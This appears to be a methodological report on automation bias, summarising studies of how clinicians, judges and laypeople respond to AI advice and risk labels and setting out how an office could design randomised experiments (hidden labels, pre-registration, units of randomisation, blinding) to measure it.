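Comparing reviewers' judgments with and without a label shows how a wrong label affects them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, from 2025, had nine readers assess 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, which is a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false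 alarm. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

False alarms therefore lowered the inexperienced readers' accuracy by 40 percentage points, and correct advice does not inflate this difference. But each group of 30 readings came from a handful of people, so one unusually trusting reader could shift the result considerably.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a larger simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy below the unaided level. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable. This figure is presumably an odds ratio, since a tenfold increase in probability is impossible if participants were right more than a tenth of the time unaided. Even so, the benefit of correct advice was large.

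*Stuck on Suggestions* cites a pooled estimate, from a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, that wrong advice from clinical decision-support systems raises the likelihood of a wrong judgment by 26 percent. A relative increase of that size would turn an error rate of 20 percent into about 25 percent. In the aneurysm study, the share of harmless scans that inexperienced readers failed to clear more than doubled, from 37 to 77 percent. Compared with the pooled estimate, the most striking experiments show unusually large effects. However, the estimate summarises a small body of research on tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs, and it predates advice from language models.

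People can also rely too little on AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial, with no planted errors, in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. Doctors with access scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access, so the doctors who had it could have scored much higher by following it more often.

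Laboratory work on criminal risk scores also suggests modest effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research on AI and judges (*Man and Machine*, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their prediction of reoffending in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another 2019 experiment, participants with algorithmic advice predicted better than those without it, but worse than the algorithm.

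### Labels that change how people weigh risk

A correct label can also distort decisions. Officials predict whether a defendant will be arrested again and decide how much risk justifies detention. A risk score is supposed to improve their predictions without changing how they weigh risk against liberty. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether the weighing stays the same.

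Green and Chen recruited 2,140 Americans online in May 2020, none of them chosen for professional experience. About half judged defendants before trial, and the rest judged applications for government home-improvement loans. Some participants saw a risk score and others didn't. The scores came from real statistical models with ordinary accuracy, so some were wrong, but the researchers hadn't planted any errors. In both settings, with or without scores, a quarter of the participants estimated the risk as a percentage and the others made the decision. Green and Chen assigned estimates and decisions to different people because asking people to estimate risk might make them think more about risk when deciding.

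In the loan setting, the scores made participants' estimates of default risk more accurate and lowered the average estimate from 38.5 to 24.3 percent. Rejections should have fallen too, but they stayed about the same, at 22.1 percent without the scores and 23.1 percent with them. Green and Chen conclude that the scores made participants more averse to risk. At an estimated risk of 30 percent, the chance of rejection in their model is 8.7 percent without the scores and 18.8 percent with them. In a simulation where the scores improved the estimates but left risk aversion unchanged, rejections fell to 14.9 percent.

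In the bail setting, participants became more sensitive to differences in risk, detaining low-risk defendants less often and high-risk defendants more often. The overall detention rate fell from 44.5 to 42.1 percent, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, whose estimated risk was higher on average. In the researchers' simulation, the change in how participants weighed risk widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percentage points. Participants seemed unaware of this change, and those who had seen scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

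Green and Chen didn't know how risky each loan applicant looked to the people who made decisions, so their conclusion about loans relies on the average estimate of the people who made predictions. The two groups may have used the score differently. The predictors earned a bonus for accuracy and answered on the same percentage scale as the score, so they had good reason to use it. The deciders got a flat payment and answered yes or no. If many of them ignored the score, rejections would have stayed the same, as they did, and Green and Chen would have counted this as greater caution. Detention rates did change in the bail setting, so at least some participants there must have used the scores.

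If the finding holds, it matters even for offices whose labels are accurate. A benefit office could introduce a good fraud score and see its staff estimate fraud more accurately, but still refuse a larger number of honest applicants because the score keeps staff thinking about fraud.

### Why the results conflict

The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. The Dutch and Greek studies compared AI with a human source and found little or no difference. The mammography study compared wrong advice with right advice and found very large differences, but the same people could produce both results.

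Expertise also helps, at least in radiology, where trained readers resisted wrong advice better than novices in all three experiments. Experience in an office may protect reviewers less, because radiologists often learn from later tests whether they were right, while a visa officer who refuses an honest applicant rarely hears about it. The Greek teachers had taught for about 20 years on average, and the AI effect did not vary significantly with experience. The effect was clearest among younger teachers and those with higher degrees, although the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap with those of their colleagues.

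Errors also differ in how easy they are to see. On the Dutch school board, plainly worded evidence against the score appeared beside it, and most participants went with that evidence. A mammogram also contains evidence against a wrong rating, but only a trained reader can find it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more as advice gets harder to check, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but misled them on hard cases. The Greek experiment is an exception, since teachers could have checked the mark by counting to four but still under-corrected it.

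Participants' earlier experience with a system probably also affects how much they trust it. The mammography readers had just seen their system get ten cases right in a row, while the Dutch participants had been told only that theirs was 95 percent accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early experiences with a system strongly influence how people use it later. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds inconsistent evidence on the effect of time pressure.

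### From simulated files to a real caseload

Suppose an office learns from a simulation that wrong labels raise its reviewers' error rate by 30 percentage points when the file contradicts the label. To estimate the effect on its caseload, the office also needs to know how often such cases occur. In the hypothetical county described earlier, 220 of 1,000 defendants had a wrong label. If the file reveals the mistake in 40 of those cases, the labels cause 12 additional wrong decisions there. In the other 180, nothing in the file contradicts the label, but it may still lead some reviewers away from a decision that would have turned out right. If that happens in 5 percent of these cases, the labels cause 9 more wrong decisions. If the 780 correct labels raise the share of right decisions by 4 percentage points, they prevent about 31 errors.

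With these invented numbers, the county has serious automation bias but still makes 10 fewer mistakes with the labels than without them. If correct labels helped by only 2 points, it would make about 5 more with the labels than without them. An experiment that plants wrong labels can estimate the 30 points, but it provides little information about how many files contradict their labels.

The rate of planted errors can also change how people behave. In the mammography study, 30 percent of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and in the ChatGPT trial, one group of doctors received wrong advice in half of their cases. Participants often notice the errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment, 82 percent of those who had received no warning still reported detecting errors, and on average they estimated the error rate at about 20 percent. A judge in the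 county would see a file that contradicts its label only about once in 25 cases. Someone who sees contradictions so rarely may stop checking, in which case a simulation with frequent errors would understate the problem.

Other differences have the opposite effect, making over-reliance more likely in online studies than in court. In court, two lawyers have reasons to point out what the label missed, and the judge may have to defend the decision. Participants in an online study have no lawyers to help them and nothing at stake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in the available evidence on real judges, which includes one randomised field trial. They also point out that laboratory participants work from a few tidy, relevant facts, whereas judges face police reports, victim statements and the defendant's demeanour. The extra information could make a simple score more attractive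 to judges, or it could lead them to overlook it.

Green and Chen argue that results from laypeople may carry over to professionals better than expected, because judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases in experiments. This is a good reason to take the mechanism seriously, but it doesn't justify assuming the same percentages. A visa officer who works alone, gets no feedback on past mistakes and handles dozens of files a day is more like the early-stage resident than a judge is, so an office with many such officers has more reason than a court to worry about the medical results.

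## Deciding what effect the experiment should measure

An office that runs its own experiment can test whether risk labels make reviewers agree with the algorithm more often, improve the overall accuracy of decisions, or mislead reviewers when the labels are wrong. The results of a single experiment can be favorable on one question and unfavorable on another.

Take an invented benefit office that pays some claims straight away and investigates others first. Its algorithm labels every claim "low risk", which means pay, or "high risk", which means investigate. The office randomly assigns 1,000 claims to a labelled group and 1,000 to an unlabelled group. It later learns from a reference standard, an independent source such as an expert panel, which decision was right in each case. In both groups, 850 claims have a correct label and 150 are mislabelled, meaning that the label points to the wrong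 decision. (Real groups would differ a little by chance.)

| | Unlabelled group | Labelled group |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions in the 850 correctly labelled cases | 680 (80%) | 765 (90%) |
| Right decisions in the 150 mislabelled cases | 105 (70%) | 60 (40%) |
| Right decisions in all 1,000 cases | 785 (78.5%) | 825 (82.5%) |
| Decisions that match the label | 725 (72.5%) | 855 (85.5%) |

### Agreement, accuracy and mislabelled cases

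The last row of the table gives the agreement rate. Because there are only two possible decisions, reviewers match the label when they get a correctly labelled case right or a mislabelled case wrong. This gives 725 matches (680 + 45) in the unlabelled group and 855 (765 + 90) in the labelled group, so showing the label raises agreement by 13 percentage points.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, object that some agreement is coincidence. Comparison with the unlabelled group largely resolves this, because it shows how much agreement there is without the label. But the increase in agreement still includes helpful and harmful influence alike. On balance, 85 of the office's 130 extra matches are errors that the label prevented and 45 are errors that it caused. If those two numbers were swapped, the label would still raise agreement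 by 13 points, but it would lower accuracy by 4 points.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report on a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0 points), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But they found no significant change in how often the judge's decisions were wrong.

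An office deciding whether to use labels at all needs to measure accuracy over all cases. In the benefit office, labels raise this accuracy by 4 points because they prevent more errors than they cause. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers measure only this kind of joint result, not over-reliance itself. A manager who saw only the 4-point rise would not know that reviewers now get most mislabelled claims wrong.

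Accuracy in mislabelled cases measures automation bias directly, because these are the only cases in which following the label is a mistake. Here it falls from 70 percent without the label to 40 percent with it. Measuring this drop requires an unlabelled group. Reviewers who saw a wrong label followed it in 90 of 150 cases, and what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view counts all 90 as over-reliance. But reviewers who saw no label made the same wrong decision in 45 cases, so the label accounts for only 45 of the 90.

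In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, participants decided both before and after seeing the advice, but an office that copied this design would be testing a different procedure from its own. Random assignment avoids this problem but measures only the net effect. A net increase of 45 errors may mean that the label caused 50 errors and prevented 5, for instance because some reviewers distrust the algorithm.

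A fall in accuracy on mislabelled cases can overstate automation bias if the reference standard is a later outcome, because some of these cases will have files that contain nothing to contradict the label. Following the label in such a case is an error but not automation bias. Where reviewers have more than two options, they can also reject a wrong label and still make the wrong decision. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, points out that a participant who departs from misleading advice may just have made a different mistake. The office should therefore count right decisions in mislabelled cases, not just departures from the label.

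### Why the office has to store hidden labels

The office can find the mislabelled claims in the labelled group by comparing each label with the reference standard. It can do this in the unlabelled group only if the algorithm scored those claims too and the office stored the hidden labels. Without hidden labels, the office would know that reviewers in the unlabelled group got 785 of 1,000 claims right, but not that they got 105 of the 150 mislabelled ones right, and it couldn't calculate the group's agreement rate.

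The true loss is 30 points, and the obvious substitute comparisons overstate it. Comparing the 40 percent with the unlabelled group's overall accuracy of 78.5 percent gives 38.5 points, which is too high because the mislabelled claims were harder even for reviewers who saw no label. Comparing it with the labelled group's 90 percent accuracy on correctly labelled claims gives 50 points, which also includes the help from correct labels.

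In the Dane County trial, court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout in only about half of them (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore identify all the cases in which the tool recommended cash bail, whether or not the judge knew it. They compared how often the judge released people who then stayed out of trouble, and found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at overriding it. Without the recommendations that were hidden from the judge, they could not have accounted for the many cases in which the judge would have disagreed with the tool anyway.

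The office should generate and store each hidden label when the reviewer receives the file, using the same software and data as for the labelled group. If it reconstructs the labels months later, its records may include facts found during an investigation, so the new label may differ from the one the reviewer would have seen.

### How many wrong labels cancel the benefit

The labels raise accuracy by 10 points on correctly labelled claims and lower it by 30 points on mislabelled ones. Which effect dominates depends on how many labels are wrong. If *w* is the share of wrong labels, *g* the gain on correctly labelled cases and *h* the loss on mislabelled ones, then:

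change in accuracy = (1 − *w*) × *g* − *w* × *h*

For the office, this is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 30, or 8.5 − 4.5, which gives the 4 points in the table. The gain and the loss cancel out when (1 − *w*) × *g* equals *w* × *h*, and solving for *w* gives the break-even point:

*w* = *g* / (*g* + *h*) = 10 / (10 + 30) = 25 percent

If more than a quarter of the labels are wrong, showing them makes decisions less accurate. If 30 percent were wrong, accuracy would be 2 percentage points lower with labels than without them. The share of wrong labels at the office is well below a quarter now, but a change in benefit rules could make the algorithm worse without anyone noticing.

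Researchers who plant errors choose *w*, and so determine much of their overall result. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a chest X-ray experiment, 6 of the 24 recommendations were wrong. At that error rate, reviewers with the same gains and losses as the benefit office's would have shown no overall effect. At the mammography study's error rate of 30 percent, they would have lost 2 points compared with having no advice, and at the ChatGPT trial's 50 percent, 10 points. The overall accuracy reported in such experiments is therefore of little use to an office unless its own error rate is similar. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice.

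Gains and losses vary widely between settings. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the figures were 13.0 and 9.6. The formula then puts the break-even point at 74 percent wrong advice for all participants and 58 percent for students. These results don't show that an AI can be wrong most of the time and still help, because people who kept catching its errors would stop listening to it, and the 13-point gain would shrink. Participants also gave an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them harder to mislead. The formula works best for error rates close to the one in the experiment that supplied *g* and *h*.

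### When one kind of error costs more

In the benefit office, a false positive is a justified claim that reviewers investigate, and a false negative is an unjustified claim that they pay. Suppose most of the wrong labels are "high", and the errors divide as follows.

| | Unlabelled group | Labelled group |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 95 | 115 |
| False negatives | 120 | 60 |
| All errors | 215 | 175 |

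The labels reduce false negatives from 120 to 60 but increase false positives from 95 to 115. To compare such errors, Ben-Michael and colleagues give a false negative a weight of 1 and express the weight of a false positive as a multiple of it. If both have a weight of 1, the labels help, because they reduce the weighted total from 215 to 175. But an investigation may leave an honest family without rent money for weeks, and the office may consider this four times as bad as paying one unjustified claim. The total is then 120 + 4 × 95 = 500 without labels and 60 + 4 × 115 = 520 with them, so the labels do more harm than good even though they still make decisions more accurate. The labels help only if a false positive is less than three times as bad as a false negative, because they prevent three false negatives for each false positive they add.

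An experiment can't determine which multiple is right. If the office's managers can't agree on one, they can still report the multiple at which the conclusion changes and argue about whether the right one is above or below it. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this in their 2024 preprint for a different comparison, between the judge deciding alone and the tool deciding alone. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below those values, the data didn't show which was better. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail, a multiple of 0.1, would therefore get no answer from this trial.

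### Labels that reviewers never open

Suppose reviewers must click to see the label, and those in the labelled group do so for 80 percent of claims. The 4-point rise in accuracy is an average over all 1,000 claims in that group, including the 200 for which the reviewer never saw the label. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of making the label available, whether or not reviewers look at it.

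The office can estimate the effect of opening the label by keeping every claim in both groups and dividing the measured effect by the share of cases in which reviewers opened the label. The rise in accuracy becomes 4 / 0.8, or 5 points. If reviewers also opened the label in 80 percent of mislabelled cases, the loss there becomes 30 / 0.8, or 37.5 points. Dropping the 200 claims with unopened labels would be less safe. Reviewers probably click more often on difficult files, and the office can't tell which files they would have clicked on in the unlabelled group, so it would have no comparable set of claims for the remaining 800.

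This calculation assumes that a label has no effect unless the reviewer opens it. That assumption would fail if reviewers took less care with a file because they knew they could open its label, or if a colleague mentioned the label to them. The calculation also assumes that nobody in the unlabelled group sees the labels.

The ChatGPT trial shows how far the two effects can differ. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an adjusted loss of 14.0 points, but only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. If the others were unaffected, the loss among those who consulted it was about 20 points. This figure is rough because the trial had 44 doctors.

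Most offices should prioritize the intention-to-treat effect, because they can decide whether to offer labels but not how attentively people read them. The effect in cases where reviewers open the label matters more if the office plans to put the label at the top of every file, where reviewers will see it. Even then, reviewers who now choose not to open labels may respond differently from those who do.

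### Naming the main measure in advance

The benefit office could truthfully announce that its labels raised agreement by 13 points, that they made decisions more accurate, or that they nearly halved accuracy when the labels were wrong. A manager who bought the algorithm and a union that opposes it would emphasize different results. The office can prevent this selective reporting by naming its main measure in a public registry before it sees any results, which is called pre-registration. Readers can then compare the announcement with the plan.

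Pre-registration also limits chance findings. An office that tests 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5 percent risk of a chance finding, has a 64 percent risk of at least one. Splitting results by claimant's age, type of benefit and reviewer's experience soon produces 20 comparisons, so a striking result from one of them is much weaker evidence if nobody planned that comparison in advance.

The registry entry for the ChatGPT trial, *Trust or Verify?*, is dated 30 April 2025, before the trial began on 20 June. It stated that blinded reviewers would score the doctors' answers, and that larger differences in score would indicate stronger automation bias. The researchers later reported that difference, 14.0 points, as their main result, although the doctors' accuracy in choosing the single most likely diagnosis fell by more, 18.3 points. The registry entry lets readers check that the researchers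 didn't choose between the two measures afterwards. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives a full protocol and statistical analysis plan for a follow-up trial on ways to reduce the bias.

The benefit office should choose its main measure to fit its question. If it wants to know whether reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes, it should register the change in accuracy on mislabelled cases. If it has to decide whether to keep the labels, it should register the change in accuracy over all cases, or in total errors weighted by seriousness if one kind of error matters more than the other. The registration should also define a right decision and say how the office will handle cases whose right answer never becomes known. If the office weights the errors, it should register how many times worse it considers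 one kind than the other, because someone who picks that number after seeing the results can go above or below three to get the conclusion they prefer. The office can still report a finding it didn't plan to look for, provided it says so and treats the finding as something to test in another experiment.

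## Assigning cases at random to review with and without the label

After the benefit office registers its main measure, it needs a procedure for choosing which claims reviewers see with a label. The simplest is to toss a coin for each new claim. But a claimant may apply again next month and be assigned to the other group, and a reviewer who has worked with labels all morning may judge unlabelled claims differently as a result. The office also has to prevent reviewers from learning the hidden labels, and avoid harming claimants for the sake of the experiment.

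### The procedure from intake to balance check

The office first writes down which claims are eligible, using only facts it knows before it assigns them to a group. It should leave out claims that the algorithm can't score and claims where the law dictates the decision, since a label can't change those decisions. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, describe a Colorado trial in which child-protection teams could see a risk score for some families but not for others. They left out 544 children whose cases went to an overflow meeting where staff didn't open the tool. An earlier draft included these children and showed a faint pattern that Grimon and Mills now consider an anomaly. Such an exclusion doesn't bias the comparison if a family's group didn't affect where its case went. Registering the rule in advance assures readers that it wasn't chosen to suit the results.

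Next, the algorithm scores every eligible claim and the office stores the label, before anyone knows the claim's group. If the software scored claims after assignment, a crash could remove claims from one group only.

The next step is the random draw, which nobody should be able to predict or influence. In Dane County, court staff gave the judge the printout if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai and colleagues explain that a clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew the pending ones, so prosecutors could not manipulate them. A random-number generator is safer, because with an odd-even rule anyone who reads the case number can tell which group the case is in. The office can also draw separately among "high" and "low" claims, so that both groups get equal numbers of each.

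The program that assigns claims at random should be tested on old claims before the launch. In the Colorado trial, a coding error meant that for a small subset of children the chance of getting a score depended on how many siblings they had. Grimon and Mills corrected for this by comparing children from sibling groups of the same size.

When a reviewer opens a claim, the software shows or hides the label and logs what appeared on the screen and when. The time matters because a label can't influence a decision the reviewer has already made. The Colorado teams were supposed to write the score in the case document, according to the trial's entry in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry. Grimon and Mills found it there in 73 percent of the cases where it was available. Teams may have looked at the score more often than that, since people can read a score and forget to write it down.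 A software log records whether the score was displayed without relying on the team's notes, although it can't show whether anyone paid attention to it.

Finally, the office checks balance by comparing the groups on facts that predate the assignment, such as the claimant's age, the type of benefit and the label itself. Grimon and Mills tested whether such facts jointly predicted a child's group and got p = 0.74, so chance alone would produce differences at least as large about three times in four. A simpler check is to count the claims in each group. If a fair coin assigned 2,000 claims, a split as uneven as 1,080 to 920 would happen less than once in 2,000 trials. An office that finds such a split should look for a fault, such as reviewers sending back claims that arrive without a label.

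### Cases, households, reviewers, teams or days

The office can draw lots for single claims or for something larger.

| Unit of randomisation | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Differences between strict and lenient reviewers, since everyone handles both kinds of case | Repeat cases can change groups, and habits can carry over between cases |
| Household | Repeat cases changing groups | The office must recognise a family whose members or address have changed, and habits can still carry over |
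| Reviewer | Habits carrying over within one person's caseload | The office needs many reviewers, and colleagues can still influence each other |
| Team | Influence between colleagues who decide together | There are few teams, so one unusual team can distort the result |
| Day | Confusion about which cases have labels | Reviewers still alternate, repeat cases can change groups, and busy days may fall mostly in one group |

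*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published since 2023. Researchers randomised decision-makers in 189 of them, decisions in 52, and clusters of decision-makers in 11. Only 51 trials examined whether the effect changed as people gained experience with the algorithm or lasted after they lost access to it. These counts are approximate because an AI tool searched and screened the literature and extracted the data, which Wang or Baiocchi then checked, correcting the unit of randomisation 64 times.

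Repeat cases are common in child protection, and children in the Colorado trial had an average of 2.2 referrals during it. If each referral got its own coin toss, three quarters of the families with two referrals would have had a visible score at least once, as would seven eighths of those with three. A child's health a year later would then reflect decisions made both with and without the score. Grimon and Mills therefore randomised households, which they tracked through the mother because other members come and go, and each family stayed in its group if it was reported again. They contrast this with an evaluation by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which randomised by team and day, so returning families got a new draw. Imai and colleagues instead analysed only each person's first hearing, which is simpler but discards cases and leaves out what happens when a judge sees the same defendant again.

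When households are assigned at random, reviewers can still carry habits from one family's claim to another's. Someone who learns from labelled claims that the algorithm treats recent changes of address as a sign of risk may start to distrust them in unlabelled claims too. Decisions on the two groups of claims then become more alike, and the experiment understates the labels' effect. Randomly assigning reviewers instead of households prevents this, as long as the reviewers don't discuss their cases with each other. But in an office with ten reviewers, the three strictest could easily end up in the same group, and adding more claims wouldn't fix that.

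Cases can also affect each other by competing for the same resources, as Wang and Baiocchi warn. Suppose the benefit office splits 2,000 claims evenly between the two groups and can investigate 800. Without labels, it would investigate 400 in each group. If labels prompt reviewers to investigate 440 in the labelled group, only 360 places remain for the unlabelled group. The investigation rates then differ by 8 percentage points, although the labels raised the labelled group's rate by only 4. The office can give each group its own quota, but then labels can change only which claims reviewers choose, not the total number of investigations. To measure the effect on the total, it would have to randomise whole branches with separate budgets.

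For most offices, the household or the individual claimant is the best unit to randomize. This keeps repeat cases in the same group and allows each reviewer's decisions to be compared with and without the label. The remaining danger is that seeing labels on some cases could change how reviewers treat the rest.

### How the share and order of labelled cases can change behaviour

In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) argue that the experimenter partly determines how strongly reviewers respond to an algorithm. They define responsiveness as the probability of following the recommendation when it contradicts what the reviewer would have decided alone. Reviewers like to apply a consistent method, so someone who sees labels on few cases may ignore them, while someone who sees them on every case builds them into the routine. In the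 simplest version of their model:

responsiveness = *b* + *a* × *s*

Here *s* is the share of the reviewer's earlier cases that had a label, *b* is the responsiveness of a reviewer who has seen no labels, and *a* is the strength of the habit. If *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4, a reviewer who has seen labels on half of all cases follows about 40 percent of the labels that contradict their own judgement, and one who has seen labels on every case follows 60 percent.

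Suppose also that investigations would rise by 25 percentage points if reviewers always followed the labels. A trial that labels half of each reviewer's cases would then show a rise of 10 points (0.4 × 25). A trial that labels every case for one reviewer and none for another would show a rise of 15 points (0.6 × 25). The second figure is the relevant one for an office that plans to label every case, so randomising individual cases would understate the effect by a third.

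In this model, the order of the cases also affects how often a reviewer follows the labels. If a reviewer has 100 cases and the 50 labelled ones come first, the labelled share of cases seen so far stays at 100 percent during those 50, and the reviewer follows about 60 percent of contradicting labels. If the labelled cases come last, the share climbs slowly from zero to a half, and the reviewer follows about 32 percent on average. The same reviewer would therefore look almost twice as responsive when the labelled cases come first, even though the cases are the same. Mixing the cases at random keeps the share close to a half after the first few.

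Reviewers can also respond less to labels as they see more of them. Raji and Liu model reviewers who respond less as "high" labels accumulate, because they can act on only a limited number, and reviewers who lose trust as they discover the algorithm's mistakes. A trial that labels half of the cases shows such reviewers fewer "high" labels and fewer mistakes than full use would, so it overstates the effect that labels would have in full use. Reviewers lose trust this way only if they find out that a label was wrong, which seldom happens in a visa office.

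Raji and Liu simulated these behaviours rather than observing them. They added invented judges who followed their models to the Dane County data and recalculated the results. Changing how they distributed the labelled cases among the judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. This shows how much the design could matter if the models are right. The real trial had one judge, who saw the printout in about half of the cases throughout, so its data can't show how that judge would have behaved with a printout every time.

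Imai and colleagues tested for spillover between cases and found none, but they acknowledged that the test might be too weak to detect it, as Wang and Baiocchi note. Raji and Liu object that the test reshuffles the order of the cases but keeps the share of labelled cases the same. It could reveal a judge who reacts to the previous case, but not one who has settled into a habit because half of all cases have a printout. The objection is sound and applies to any test that never varies the share.

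Wang and Baiocchi propose a five-week trial that varies reviewers' exposure to the labels. Some reviewers see labels every week and some never do. Others start without labels and get them from week 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the rest start with labels and lose them in one of those weeks. In week 4, the office can compare reviewers who have had labels since the start with those seeing them for the first time, and any difference comes from getting used to the labels. Comparing the first-time users with reviewers who have never had labels gives the immediate effect. The office can also compare reviewers who have just lost their labels with those who never had any, to see whether working with the algorithm has weakened or improved reviewers' own judgement.

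This design needs many reviewers. Running it for five weeks requires ten different schedules, each with at least one reviewer and preferably many more. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, the design needed about 175 reviewers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising single decisions when habits were strong, and about 3,700 when they were weak. With fewer reviewers, randomising single decisions gave a biased estimate that was still closer to the truth on average.

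A benefit office with 40 reviewers can use a less demanding check. It randomises claimants as before, but also randomly assigns half of its reviewers to see labels on a fifth of their claims and the other half to see them on four fifths. If labels sway the reviewers who see them more often much more than the others, the effect when every claim has a label is probably larger than the trial's average. With so few reviewers, the check would detect only a large difference between the groups, so finding none would not rule out a smaller one.

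### Separating the label from what comes with it

If an experiment gave one group of Dutch visa applications both the label "intensive" and the longer review that comes with it, and gave the other group neither, researchers couldn't tell which of the two changed the decisions. A two-by-two design randomises them separately, with one coin toss for the label and another for the longer review. The table gives invented refusal rates for applications that the algorithm marks "intensive".

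| | Normal time | Double time |
|---|---|---|
| Label hidden | 20% | 24% |
| Label shown | 26% | 36% |

Applications with both the label and double time have a refusal rate 16 percentage points above those with neither. The label alone adds 6 points and the extra time alone adds 4. The remaining 6 points appear only when an application has both, perhaps because an officer who has read "intensive" uses the extra time to look for reasons to refuse. If these refusals are wrong, the office could keep the extra time and hide the label.

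A random selection of applications with the other labels must also get double time, because if only "intensive" applications got it, a long slot would reveal the hidden label. The design uses cases efficiently because, with 250 applications in each cell, it still estimates the average effect of the label by comparing 500 applications with 500. Estimating the additional effect of the combination with the same precision takes about four times as many applications.

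Many offices require a supervisor's approval only when a reviewer departs from the label. A reviewer who can't see the label can't follow this rule, and a message that a decision needs approval would reveal the label. The office should instead require approval for a particular decision, whatever the label is. For example, reviewers could need a supervisor's approval to pay without an investigation in a random half of all claims. The experiment can then show whether reviewers follow "high" labels because they believe them or because disagreeing takes more work.

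When a trial has to fit into an agency's daily work, additional groups are often the first thing cut. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the Colorado researchers planned a two-by-two design in which teams would see a risk score, an explanation of the score, both or neither. They expected the groups with only one of the two to be too small for firm conclusions. The agency's partner organisation then asked them to keep just two groups, one with the score and one without, so the trial couldn't measure what an explanation would have added.

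### Blinding, leaks and missing labels

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which group a case is in. Reviewers can't be blinded, because they can see whether a case has a label, but almost everyone else can be. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that defendants in Dane County didn't know whether the judge had the recommendation, so the recommendation could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption fails if a judge tells a defendant, "The tool rates you as high risk", and the warning itself makes the defendant more careful. The office should therefore ask reviewers not to mention labels to claimants during the trial, unless the law requires them to.

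Staff who handle the case later should not see the label either. Allegheny County (2024) states that once staff have decided to investigate a family, neither the investigator nor any caseworker sees the score. If they did, a high score might lead them to search harder and find more, which would make the original decision look right. The people who determine what the correct decision was should not see the label for the same reason.

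In the Colorado trial, writing the score in the team's notes confirmed that the team had seen it, but it also meant that investigators could in theory see it. Grimon and Mills heard of no instance in which an investigator read those notes. A log that only the research team could open would have confirmed that the team had seen the score without exposing it to investigators.

Labels can also leak to the reviewers of unlabelled cases. If "high" claims go into a separate queue, have a shorter deadline or go to a senior colleague, the reviewer can work out the label without seeing it. Notes from an earlier claim may also mention it. If reviewers learned the hidden label in a fifth of the unlabelled cases and reacted to it as usual, the benefit office's true loss of 30 points on mislabelled claims would appear to be 24.

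Reviewers can agree with hidden labels even when nothing has leaked. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched about 70 percent of the recommendations that staff had withheld. A better test for a leak is to show a colleague outside the trial the queue, the deadline, the cover sheet and everything else except the file's contents, and ask them to guess each case's label. If they are right more often than they would be by always naming the most common label, something other than the file's contents is revealing it.

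Reviewers can infer something about a case from a missing label. If the screen normally shows a red warning for "high" and nothing for "low", they will read a blank space in the unlabelled group as "low". The experiment would then compare the true label with an accidental "low" instead of with no label. Past system failures can also affect how reviewers read a blank. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large American county where a technical constraint in the case management system caused access to a child-protection score to vary. In an office where scores used to fail mainly for families with few records, staff may have learned to read a blank as "no history".

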